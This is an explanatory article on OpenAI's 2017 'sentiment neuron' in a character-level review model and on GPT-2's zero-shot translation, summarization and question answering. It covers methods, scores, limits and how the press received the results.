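# The 2017 sentiment neuron and GPT-2's zero-shot abilities as signs of unplanned capability

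## Language models and task training before 2017

In 2017 and 2019 the research laboratory OpenAI published two experiments with language models, programs that give a probability to each possible next character or word of a text. The 2017 model had learned only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, and the researchers found a single number inside it that tracked how favourable a review was. GPT-2, the 2019 model, had learned only to predict the next word of web pages, yet it could translate, summarize and answer questions to a limited extent without training on those tasks. People interpreted these results very differently over the next few years, and much of the disagreement was about how surprising they were. That depends on what researchers at the time expected programs to do, and why.

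### Predicting the next symbol

After the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a decent language model gives a good share of the probability to "blue" or "clear" and next to none to "refrigerator". The example comes from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook. Smith (2017), in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of teaching notes from the period, described the whole business as "assigning probabilities to pieces of language". The pieces can be whole sentences, because a model that predicts one word at a time also gives a probability to any text. One multiplies the predictions together:

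P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given everything before it. A model can also use other symbols in place of words, such as characters or bytes (the eight-digit binary codes in which computers store text, with one byte for an ordinary English letter). GPT-2 uses word pieces, so a common word is one symbol and a rare word is several.

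The simplest way to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it is to count. Jurafsky and Martin do this with 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley, using only the one preceding word. A quarter of the sentences begin with "I". The probability that "want" follows "I" is 0.33, that "English" follows "want" is 0.0011, that "food" follows "English" is 0.5, and that the sentence ends after "food" is 0.68. Multiplying these gives 0.000031, the model's probability for "I want English food". In the same table, "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does, which reflects what people in Berkeley like to eat, although nobody was collecting facts about food. So even a table of word pairs captures things besides grammar if they help to predict the next word.

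Counting fails for long strings of words, since most of them have never occurred before. Neural networks avoid this problem by computing the probabilities from learned numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of looking them up in a table. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many passages, to raise the probability of the symbol that actually came next. Researchers then test the model on text kept out of the training data, called a test set. If test sentences get into the training data, which is known as contamination, the scores are too high.

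The usual measure of error is the average number of bits per symbol. A symbol to which the model gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p is 1, one if p is 1/2, and more as p gets smaller. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each of three colours a probability of 1/3 has an error of 1.58 bits for every word. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.1 has an error of 0.32 bits for each "red" and 3.32 for the "blue", an average of 0.92. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits, which is 3 for the first model and 1.89 for the second. It can be read as the average number of equally likely options for each symbol.

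Lower is better on both measures. A model that gives every possible next byte equal probability scores 8 bits per byte, since a byte has 256 possible values. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports 1.12 bits per byte for its review model, a perplexity of about 2.2. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so a figure per byte cannot be compared with a figure per word.

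Language models had long served as parts of other systems. A speech recognizer, for instance, can use one to choose "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish". Jurafsky and Martin note that lower perplexity usually accompanies better performance in such systems but does not guarantee it, and they advise checking performance on the real task.

### Units, representations and linear classifiers

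The 2017 model was a recurrent network, a type that reads a text one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers along as it goes. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote both OpenAI papers, had worked on such models for years; in 2011 Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained them on characters with a new optimization method, at a time when few people used recurrent networks because they were so hard to train. In the plainest version the update is

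hₜ = tanh(W · [xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

where xₜ is the new symbol, hₜ₋₁ the old list of numbers, W the weights, and tanh a function that squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. From hₜ the network computes its probabilities for the next symbol. Each number in the list is a unit, or in popular writing a "neuron". The 2017 model had 4,096 of them.

Plain recurrent networks lose track of things quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list of numbers, the cells, with the rule

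new cell value = f × old cell value + i × g

Here g is the proposed new content, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, a cell can hold its value for hundreds of characters. OpenAI's review model used a variant of this design.

The numbers that a network holds after reading a text are its representation of that text. Since the network has to predict what comes next from these numbers, training pushes it to keep in them whatever helps the prediction. Other programs can use the representation as input, and the most common way to do so is a linear classifier. It multiplies each unit by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability, say that a review is favourable:

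score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,  P(favourable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. With the logistic function above, this method is called logistic regression. The classifier is so simple that it can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds, the representation must already contain the property in an easily readable form. If one weight is also large and the rest are close to zero, a single unit carries nearly all the information about that property.

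Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear classifiers to test whether information about some factor is present at a given layer of a network. They compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the error rate fell at almost every step from 99% for a probe on the raw image to 31% for one near the output. The training objective had acted directly only on the last layer, and they wrote that order in the earlier layers "happens only as a by-product".

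They also made clear that probe results are easy to overinterpret. No layer can contain more information about a picture than the picture itself does, but some layers hold that information in a more convenient form. They illustrate this with a lion shown as a photograph and as a page of computer code, where a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of what training has achieved, unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network. It also doesn't show that the network uses the property in its own predictions.

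### Abilities to order

Teams built language systems through supervised learning. They chose a task, collected examples labeled with the right answers, trained a model to reproduce those answers, and tested it on examples it had not seen. In the 2019 GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues still called this the dominant approach and described the resulting systems as "narrow experts".

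Producing the examples took a lot of work. Sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable text from unfavourable, was a common exercise, and one of its standard datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, had 6,920 labelled sentences from film reviews for the two-way version of the task. Crowd workers also labelled the phrases within these sentences, bringing the total to 76,961 labels. A system trained on these labels could judge film reviews, but translation required another dataset, made up of sentence pairs, and usually another model.

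Builders thus chose a system's intended ability in advance. They picked the task, paid for the data, and tested at the end how well the system performed. Systems could fail in unexpected ways, and the GPT-2 paper lists image captioners and reading-comprehension systems that behaved erratically on unfamiliar inputs. But there was little reason to look for tasks a system could do without having been trained for them. Networks trained for one task did, however, contain useful intermediate features that nobody had labelled. Image classifiers developed detectors for edges, textures and objects, and by 2017 reusing these for other vision tasks was routine, though turning them into a new ability still took new training.

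Researchers tried to train one model on many tasks at once. According to the GPT-2 paper, the two most ambitious attempts before it had combined 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs. The paper suggested that if systems need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well, a general system might need hundreds or thousands of such pairs, far more than anyone was likely to build by hand.

Each task also had its customary score.

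- **Accuracy** is the share of test items that the system gets right.
- **F1** combines precision (how much of what the system returned is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it returned) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall); in question answering it compares words, so that "Darwin" for "Charles Darwin" earns 0.67 where a test of exact match would give nothing.
- **BLEU** scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in human translations of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short.
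- **ROUGE** scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, counting single words, word pairs or the longest sequence of words that both have in the same order.

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a text shares with a reference, so a good translation that uses different words can score badly. They are more useful for comparing systems than for judging how good any one system is.

### Learning without labels

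In unsupervised learning, a model trains on unlabeled data with an objective derived from the data itself, such as reconstructing the input or predicting the next symbol. This approach was attractive because there is far more text than anyone will ever label. Radford and colleagues noted in 2017 that such objectives are proxies and do not directly encourage representations that are good for any particular task. A model may use its capacity to learn spelling, for example, rather than features that the task requires.

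By 2017, word vectors had become a common part of language systems. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words that appear near it. Topic models, which group the words in a collection of texts by theme, could find recognizable themes, such as art or education, without labeled data.

Whole sentences were harder to represent. The best-known attempt, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on books to predict the sentences before and after a given one, and researchers then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representation. On a standard set of film-review sentences, an improved version reached 79.5% accuracy, against 83.1% for the best supervised system in Radford and colleagues' comparison. Supervised models continued to do better even where they had only a few thousand labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that the training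 text was part of the problem, because novels have little in common with reviews of consumer goods and a model of limited size retains what is useful for predicting the text it was trained on.

Researchers who used fine-tuning first trained a network on unlabelled text, then adjusted its weights by training it on labelled examples for one task. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le did this in 2015, with next-word prediction as one of the objectives for the first stage, and their networks beat identical ones that started from random weights. By 2019, as Radford and colleagues recount in the GPT-2 paper, the field had moved from transferring word vectors to transferring nearly the whole network. Prediction had become good preparation for learning a task, but people still had to choose the task and provide labelled examples.

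### The quotation and line-position units of 2015

Both OpenAI papers cite *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) as a precedent. In it, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character of two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux source code (about 6.2 million), and then looked at what individual cells did as the networks processed the text.

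Some of the cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and fell slowly with each character until the line ended, so it tracked position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, code comments, or the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. Such cells would help the model predict the next character. The novel's file had a line break roughly every 70 characters, and a model can predict the break only if it tracks the length of the line. To predict a closing quotation mark, it needs some trace of the opening one.

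Engineers already knew that an LSTM could in principle keep track of whether it was inside a quotation, and they could have set the weights of a cell to do this by hand. It was less certain that ordinary training on real text would produce such a cell, particularly because training passed corrections back over only 100 characters at a time. Yet the quotation cell held its value across a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspected that the cell had formed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

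They displayed the cells as coloured text in a few chosen examples and gave no figure for how often the quotation cell was right. They also did not test whether changing a cell's value changed the predictions. Their stronger evidence came from comparing the network's predictions with those of a counting model based on the preceding 20 characters. Their largest network predicted both texts better, although it took up 11 megabytes and the counting model's table took up 3 gigabytes. Its advantage was large on the characters that depend on much earlier text, such as line breaks and closing brackets. For the brace that closes a block of code, the advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew up to a distance of about 60, and slowly shrank after that.

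Karpathy and colleagues did not conclude from this that larger models would learn increasingly abstract features. They compared a small network with one that had 26 times as many parameters. The larger one made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but 81% of the improvement was on characters that a simple model based on counts of short character sequences could also have predicted. They thought that further progress might need new designs "instead of simply scaling up the basic model".

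Quotation marks and line lengths are features of typography. A cell that tracks them helps the model predict particular characters, which requires no understanding of the text. A review's sentiment is a matter of meaning, and no single character depends on it in the same way. Radford and colleagues said they chose to train on bytes partly because it was not yet clear whether such a low-level objective would produce representations of anything so high-level.

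## The 2017 review model and its sentiment unit

Training on novels had seemed a poor preparation for judging reviews, so Radford and colleagues gave the byte-level approach favourable conditions. They picked one task, sentiment analysis, and trained a large model on a very large amount of text similar to the text it would be tested on. They hoped for a good representation of sentiment, but nothing in the paper suggests that they expected to find it in a single unit. The paper appeared on 5 April 2017, and OpenAI's blog post, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, followed a day later.

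### Training on Amazon reviews

The training text was an existing collection of Amazon product reviews from May 1996 to July 2014. Without duplicates, it held over 82 million reviews and 38 billion bytes, or about 460 bytes per review. Researchers usually tested character-level models on much less text. The Hutter Prize text from Wikipedia, a standard benchmark, has 100 million bytes, so the review collection was about 380 times as large.

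To choose a design, the researchers trained several smaller networks on the reviews and compared how well they predicted the text. Sentiment played no part in this choice. The winner was a multiplicative LSTM, which Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced the year before. In an ordinary LSTM, the new character and the old state each pass through a fixed set of weights, and the network adds the results. The old state therefore contributes the same amount to the sum whichever character arrives. The multiplicative version first computes an intermediate state

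mₜ = (A xₜ) ⊙ (B hₜ₋₁)

and uses it in place of hₜ₋₁ in the rest of the update, including the gates. A and B are learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. Since xₜ only marks which character has arrived, A xₜ is a list of multipliers that belongs to that character. The multipliers can strengthen, weaken or reverse parts of the old state, so in effect the network has a different update rule for every character.

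The multiplication comes from the character models that Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained in 2011. Krause and colleagues combined it with the LSTM's gates and argued that the combination would recover faster from surprises. On the most surprising tenth of the characters in the Hutter Prize text, their network and an ordinary two-layer LSTM both had an error of about 6.3 bits per character. On the character right after a surprise, the multiplicative network's error was 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for the ordinary LSTM.

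OpenAI's version had a single layer of 4,096 units and about as many parameters as there were reviews. It went through the reviews once, in 1 million weight updates, each based on 128 256-byte stretches of text. The network carried its state over from one stretch to the next, so it could use information from more than 256 bytes back, but the corrections to its weights were calculated only within each stretch. Training took about a month on four graphics processors, at 12,500 characters per second. The trained network reached the 1.12 bits per byte mentioned earlier. Krause and colleagues' best network scored 1.24 on the Hutter Prize text, but that text contains markup and several languages, so the two scores are little help in judging which network was better.

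### How the unit came to light

To use the model for sentiment analysis, the researchers set its state to zeros, ran it over a sentence or a review, and applied tanh to the values of its 4,096 cells after the last character. A line break marked the end of a review in the training text, so they replaced line breaks inside each test text with spaces to keep the model from resetting its state halfway through. They then fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples.

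With 4,096 inputs and only a few labelled examples, a classifier can easily find weights that fit the examples by coincidence. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. Under an L1 penalty, the classifier minimizes

error on the labelled examples + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 then lowers the sum by only 0.0003, so small weights cost next to nothing and most of them survive. Under L1 the same step lowers the sum by 0.01, exactly as much as shrinking a weight from 1.01 to 1.00. A weight that does not reduce the error by more than it costs therefore goes all the way to zero.

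Radford and colleagues followed the skip-thought researchers' procedure for text classification, except that they replaced the L2 penalty with L1 because it worked better when labelled examples were very scarce. OpenAI recounts that they were trying to reduce the number of labels needed when they noticed that the L1 classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". They compared how much each unit contributed on several datasets, and one stood out.

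A sparse classifier is only weak evidence that a single unit carries the sentiment information, because an L1 penalty could keep one of several units with the same information and set the weights of the others to zero. The researchers therefore tested the unit alone on IMDB film reviews. Its values at the end of the reviews formed two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A simple cut-off between the groups classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with the 91.87% that a strong supervised system based on words and short word sequences had reached.

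A classifier with access to all 4,096 units got 92.88%, only 0.58 percentage points more. Radford and colleagues concluded that the single unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the comparison supports. The other 4,095 units add very little once the classifier has the sentiment unit, but they might still contain much of the same information. Other researchers later tested this by removing the unit and measuring how well a classifier did with the rest.

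The researchers also coloured the text of reviews according to the unit's value after each character. The value changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and it also changed at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. So the unit responded to more than single words, at least in this example. The six reviews shown in the paper came from 100 that the researchers had picked for high contrast, so they are a poor guide to how the unit behaves on an average review.

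The unit is unlikely to have been an accident of a single training run. In a version of the paper submitted to a 2018 conference, Radford and colleagues report training a second model with the same settings, except for a change in how they expressed its weights mathematically. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on the IMDB reviews, slightly more than the first model's. This evidence is limited because both models had the same design and learned from the same reviews.

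### The classifier's scores

The best-known result came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the classifier judged 91.8% of film-review sentences correctly. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 labels for whole sentences.

The small number of labels it needed was more striking. The researchers fitted the classifier to small samples of the labelled sentences and averaged the results over 100 runs. It matched a well-known supervised network with 11 examples and the ensemble with 232, while both of those systems had used all 6,920. So few labels were enough because a single unit already separated favourable from hostile text, which left the classifier little to learn beyond which unit to use and which end of its range was favourable. The method reduced only the need for labels, since the model had first been trained on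 82 million reviews.

The model did less well on other tests in the paper, as the table shows. The last column gives the best score by any other system in the paper's comparison.

| Test | Task | Review model | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Treebank, two-way | favourable or unfavourable film-review sentences | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford Treebank, five-way | the same with five grades | 52.9% | 53.6% |
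| MR | sentiment of film-review sentences | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| CR | sentiment of product-review sentences | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentences | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MPQA | positive or negative opinions | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| IMDB | sentiment of whole film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp | sentiment of whole business reviews | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Microsoft Paraphrase | whether two sentences mean the same | 75.0% | 77.4% |
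| SICK | how closely two sentences are related (correlation with human ratings) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

The model beat every other system only on the three two-way tests that used single sentences from reviews. One of those results, on product reviews, is doubtful because the test sentences came from Amazon and, as the paper acknowledges, almost certainly overlap with the training text. On MPQA, the model did slightly worse than the improved skip-thought vectors, which scored 89.3%, even though the task is very close to sentiment analysis. The researchers called it confusing that the same representation could set a record on the two-grade version of the Stanford test but not on the five-grade version.

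### Fixing the unit while the model writes

Radford and colleagues also changed the sentiment unit's value to test whether it affected the model's predictions, which Karpathy and colleagues had not done with their quotation cell. A program generates text from a language model by drawing the next character at random according to the model's probabilities, feeding it back as input, and repeating. The researchers did this while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or at −1 throughout and letting the other units change as usual.

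With the unit set to 1, the model wrote about trousers with nicely matched seams and a hammock that "stays in place". With the unit set to −1, it wrote about an empty package that was "a waste of time and money" and about earphones that did not fit. The products differed across samples, so the setting seems to have changed the attitude of the reviews without limiting them to one subject. The OpenAI post described the unit as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of the text. Other researchers had recently built models designed to separate the content of a text from attributes such as sentiment or tense. Nobody had designed the review model to do this, but overwriting one number controlled the sentiment of its text.

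Fixing the sentiment unit at a positive or negative value controlled the tone of the generated reviews imperfectly. The paper prints five samples for each setting, and three of the five negative ones open with praise. One starts with "Great little item" and goes on to complain that it was hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues said that all the negative samples contained some negative sentences but that some also contained positive ones. They suspected this was because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training text.

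"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" does not report how often the generated reviews had the intended sentiment, or what happened when other units were fixed in the same way. The samples are good evidence that the model uses the sentiment unit when it predicts text, but they do not show how strongly the unit affects those predictions, or whether other units have a similar effect.

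### The plateau on Yelp and other limits

The Yelp test had 598,000 labelled reviews, at least ten times as many examples as any other test in the paper, and the researchers used it to measure how much the classifier improved with more labels. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten examples, and using ten thousand times as many raised it by only a little over one percentage point, to 95.22%. With plenty of labels, a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most frequent words and word sequences of up to five words did slightly better, at 95.64%, even though the first classifier was built on a model trained for a month on Amazon reviews.

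Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and gave several reasons for it. Yelp reviews are about businesses, where hospitality, location and atmosphere matter, but product reviews rarely mention these. A linear classifier on a fixed representation will also eventually stop improving, whereas a complex model trained for the task can keep learning from new labels. The ceiling also fits the researchers' IMDB findings. If nearly all the usable signal is in one number, a few examples are enough to find it, and more labels add little.

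The model also had trouble with long documents. The researchers thought its final state mostly reflects the last few sentences, because it reads byte by byte and has difficulty remembering information over hundreds or thousands of steps. They described the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. A review that complains for three paragraphs but ends with praise could therefore leave the unit at a positive value. To address this, OpenAI suggested models that work on several timescales at once.

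The SICK test, in which the model did worst compared with its rivals, consists of sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", taken from descriptions of pictures and videos. Skip-thought vectors, trained on novels, had a correlation of 0.858 with the human ratings, compared with 0.792 for the review model. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* attributes the skip-thought model's weak results on sentiment to its training on books. It explains the review model's result on SICK in the same way, saying it is just as unrealistic to expect a model trained on product reviews to represent the precise meaning of a caption. It suggests, among other further work, training on a wider mix of texts.

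### Why sentiment, and why one unit?

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" calls it "an open question" why the model recovered sentiment in such a "precise, disentangled, interpretable, and manipulable way". The paper offers some guesses, which bear on both why the model tracked sentiment at all and why it did so in a single number.

The authors guessed that sentiment helps with prediction. After a complaint about a cracked lid, "I am very" is more likely to be followed by "disappointed" than "happy". The same attitude affects the choice of adjectives, the advice to other buyers and the closing remark, so a running estimate of sentiment can improve predictions a little in many places. The authors saw the unit as a scaled-up example of the cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found for quotations and line positions. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it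 by disabling the unit and measuring how much the error per byte rises, but the paper does not report that figure.

This does not explain why the information ended up in one unit. A network could also spread sentiment over hundreds of units, and a linear classifier could recover it just as easily from a weighted sum of them. The authors suggested that the LSTM's gates might favour single units because each gate value multiplies only one cell.

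Forget gates could favor storing sentiment in a cell of its own. Suppose one cell holds s + t and another holds s − t, where s is the sentiment so far and t is something short-lived, such as whether the current word is a verb. A classifier can still recover the sentiment, because adding the two cells gives 2s. But the network must soon drop t and keep s, and its forget gates cannot do this, because scaling s + t shrinks both parts equally. If s and t have separate cells, the network can keep s with a gate near 1 and drop t with a gate near 0. Sentiment lasts much longer than most of what a character-level model tracks, so it would gain more than most features from having its own cell.

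The paper has only two sentences on the gates and does not test their role, for example by comparing the network with one that lacks them. It also mentions that small groups of numbers in word2vec, a popular program for computing word vectors, were strongly associated with particular tasks. Word2vec has no gates, so if the two phenomena are related, the gates cannot be the whole explanation.

### Reception in 2017

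OpenAI's post made the result sound more surprising and more general than the paper did. In the post, the researchers wrote that they were "very surprised" that predicting the next character had led to "discovering the concept of sentiment", and they introduced the name "sentiment neuron" for what the paper calls the "sentiment unit". They also believed that the phenomenon was "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step in their input, and proposed trying the same with video. This was an early form of the view that prediction produces abilities as a side effect. The evidence for it at the time was one property in a model trained on one kind of text.

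The post acknowledged that the results were weaker on long documents and that the model performed worse the less a text resembled a review. It also called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear". Jack Clark similarly described "a surprising, mysterious result" in issue 37 of his newsletter *Import AI* (2017). Clark worked at OpenAI and had co-written the post, so his was not an independent assessment.

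Some press coverage reported the surprising result but left out its limits. Futurism, a technology news site, took most of its report from the post and explained unsupervised learning as "an AI capable of learning on its own". It wrongly said that the network had trained itself to analyze sentiment "by classifying reviews as either positive or negative". The network had only predicted characters, and the researchers fitted a classifier to its state with labelled examples. The most excited account was Fanatical Futurist's *An AI backed by Elon Musk just ‘evolved’ to learn by itself* (2017), which commented on the discovery only with "Magic" and placed it on the path to artificial general intelligence. Both articles repeated the record on the Stanford test, but neither mentioned Yelp, long documents or the poor results outside reviews. Both also quoted the sentence about the mystery, which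 in this setting sounded more like part of the attraction than a caution.

People who worked with data were more interested in using the model. Tristan Handy named the post as one of two must-reads in his data-science newsletter and noted that it came with code. OpenAI had also released the trained weights, and researchers at Harvard loaded the model into a tool for visualizing LSTMs so that anyone could inspect its units. On the forum of fast.ai, which offers deep-learning courses, a user posted *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron*. The user had neither the money nor the time to repeat the training, and asked whether the released weights might work for other text tasks and where the approach would fail. The paper's own results suggest that it would fail on text other than reviews.

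## GPT-2's translation, summarization and question answering

The review model had learned from one kind of text, and the researchers needed labelled examples to classify sentiment with it. OpenAI trained its next two language models on a wider range of texts and began to test whether a model could do a task by continuing a suitable piece of text, without a classifier or labels.

### Two precedents from 2018

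*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) described the first GPT, a language model trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI presented it as a follow-up to the sentiment neuron. Most of the paper is about fine-tuning the model, which then set records on 9 of 12 datasets. The researchers also wanted to know why learning to predict text prepared the model so well for other tasks. They suspected that it had already learned parts of those tasks, so they devised ways to get answers from it before any fine-tuning.

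For sentiment, they took a sentence from a film review, added the word "very", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to two possible next words. The sentence counted as favourable if

P("positive" | sentence + "very") > P("negative" | sentence + "very")

The "very" test was right for about 80% of the sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 91.3%, close to that of the 2017 classifier. That classifier had learned which unit to use from labelled examples. The "very" test needed no labels, but someone had to think of a text in which the right answer was also a likely next word.

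The other tests worked in similar ways. The researchers judged a sentence grammatical if its average log-probability per word piece was above a threshold. For multiple-choice questions from school reading exams, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest probability after the passage and the question. To resolve ambiguous pronouns, as in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

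Scores on all these tests rose steadily as the model trained, while networks with random weights did no better than chance. That comparison matters because Alain and Bengio had found that probes can score well even on layers with random weights. Many scores were still low, and on the reading exams the model did worse than a simple method that slides a window over the passage and looks for matching words.

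The other precedent was an accidental result in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018). Liu, Saleh and colleagues at Google Brain used about 1.9 million articles to train models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title and a selection of source documents. While reading the output, they noticed that the models were also translating names into other languages, which they called "an unexpected side-effect". In an article about an Indian politician called Rohit Viswanath, for example, a model added the name in Hindi script. Liu and colleagues did not evaluate this systematically, but they found that the translations were often correct and often missing from the real article. They also concluded that the models were not simply copying names from the sources, because some came out in the wrong language. One name labelled "Ukrainian", for instance,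 has the Russian spelling.

Translating names was a narrow ability, closer to transliteration than to translation, and the models could learn it fairly directly from their training data. English Wikipedia articles about people from other countries often give the name in its original script in the first line, so there were many examples to learn from, though nobody had collected the articles for that purpose. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues mention this result alongside the 2015 quotation and line-position cells, and they call the translated names "more inspirational" than the cells.

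Liu and colleagues also designed a model that treated the source documents and the finished article as a single text, with a special marker in between, and learned to predict each next word. To generate an article, they gave the model the sources and the marker and let it continue. The first GPT used the same kind of network, and the tests of GPT-2 used much the same format. Liu and colleagues' marker got its meaning from training on articles and their sources, whereas the GPT-2 researchers had to find markers that already had a meaning in web text.

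### The model and WebText

Both GPT models are Transformers. The review model had to carry everything it knew about a text forward in a fixed list of numbers, but a Transformer can consult earlier parts of the text directly. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every word piece: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for the piece at position t is a weighted average of the values up to that point,

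outputₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

where the weight aₜⱼ is large if the query at t matches the key at j. The network multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products, divides by the square root of their length, and rescales the results so that the weights sum to 1. It learns how to compute the queries, keys and values during training. If a prompt contains an example translation 200 words back, the model can therefore still use its exact words, whereas a recurrent network would have to have kept them in its state.

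Radford and colleagues trained four models of this type and called only the largest GPT-2, although people later used the name for all four.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per word piece in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

The smallest GPT-2 model is the same size as the first GPT, and the second smallest matches the largest version of BERT, a 2018 Google model. All four can take in 1,024 word pieces at a time, twice as many as the first GPT. Their vocabulary of 50,257 pieces includes every byte, so they can process any text, including French.

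Radford and colleagues built a new training set, WebText, from web pages on which people happened to demonstrate many different tasks, without choosing those tasks in advance. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, contained a lot of unintelligible text. An earlier team had dealt with this by keeping only the documents most similar to the test they cared about, but Radford and colleagues wanted to avoid making that kind of choice in advance. They relied on Reddit users to filter pages instead, collecting every page linked from a post that had received at least 3 karma (roughly, net votes from other users). This gave them 45 million links. After text extraction, deduplication and other cleaning, the version used for the paper had slightly over 8 million documents from before the end of 2017, totaling 40 GB.

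GPT-2 was trained on hardly more text than the 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews that OpenAI had used in 2017. The main differences were that GPT-2's text was more varied, its network was of a different type, and it had almost 20 times as many parameters as the review model.

The researchers removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data because many test datasets draw on it, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. They also removed non-English pages. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) later explained in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, that this was out of concern about the model's limited capacity.

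GPT-2 did best on tests that closely resembled its training. It predicted text from seven of eight standard datasets better than any earlier model, including models trained on those datasets. It also set records of 63.24% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 70.70% on a test of resolving 273 ambiguous pronouns. The exception among the eight datasets was one with shuffled sentences, where GPT-2's perplexity was 42, worse than the record of 22. Shuffling removes the long-range context that a Transformer can use.

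### Four tasks in the form of text to continue

Translation, summarization and question answering are further from next-word prediction, because a model could continue the text plausibly without doing the task. OpenAI called GPT-2's performance on these tasks "rudimentary" in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The table shows what the researchers put in the prompts and how the model scored.

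| Task and test | Prompt | GPT-2 | Simple method | Specialized systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (CNN and Daily Mail) | article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.40 (average ROUGE) | 20.98, three random sentences | 32.75 |
| Translation, English to French | example pairs, then a sentence and "=" | 5 BLEU | slightly higher, word-by-word substitution | – |
| Translation, French to English | example pairs, then a sentence and "=" | 11.5 BLEU | – | 33.5, without training on translated pairs |
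| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | passage, conversation so far, then "A:" | 55 F1 | – | close to 89 |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | example questions with answers, then a question | 4.1% correct | 1.0%, most common answer for each type of question | 30–50% |

To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR" after the text. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people on the web often write it before a short version of a long post. GPT-2 then generated 100 word pieces, each chosen at random from the two most probable, which led to less repetition than always taking the top one. The researchers used the first three sentences as the summary and compared them with the highlights that the news site had published with the article.

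GPT-2's average summarization score was only 0.42 points above that of three sentences picked at random from the article. On word pairs, one of the three measures in that average, GPT-2 scored 8.27 and the random sentences scored 8.63. These scores somewhat understate the quality of the summaries, because sentences from the article share much of their wording with the highlights used for scoring, while GPT-2 wrote its own sentences. The summaries also tended to focus on the end of the article and mix up details, such as how many cars were in a crash. One summary, of an article about private submarines, repeated itself by recommending a vessel for "diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving".

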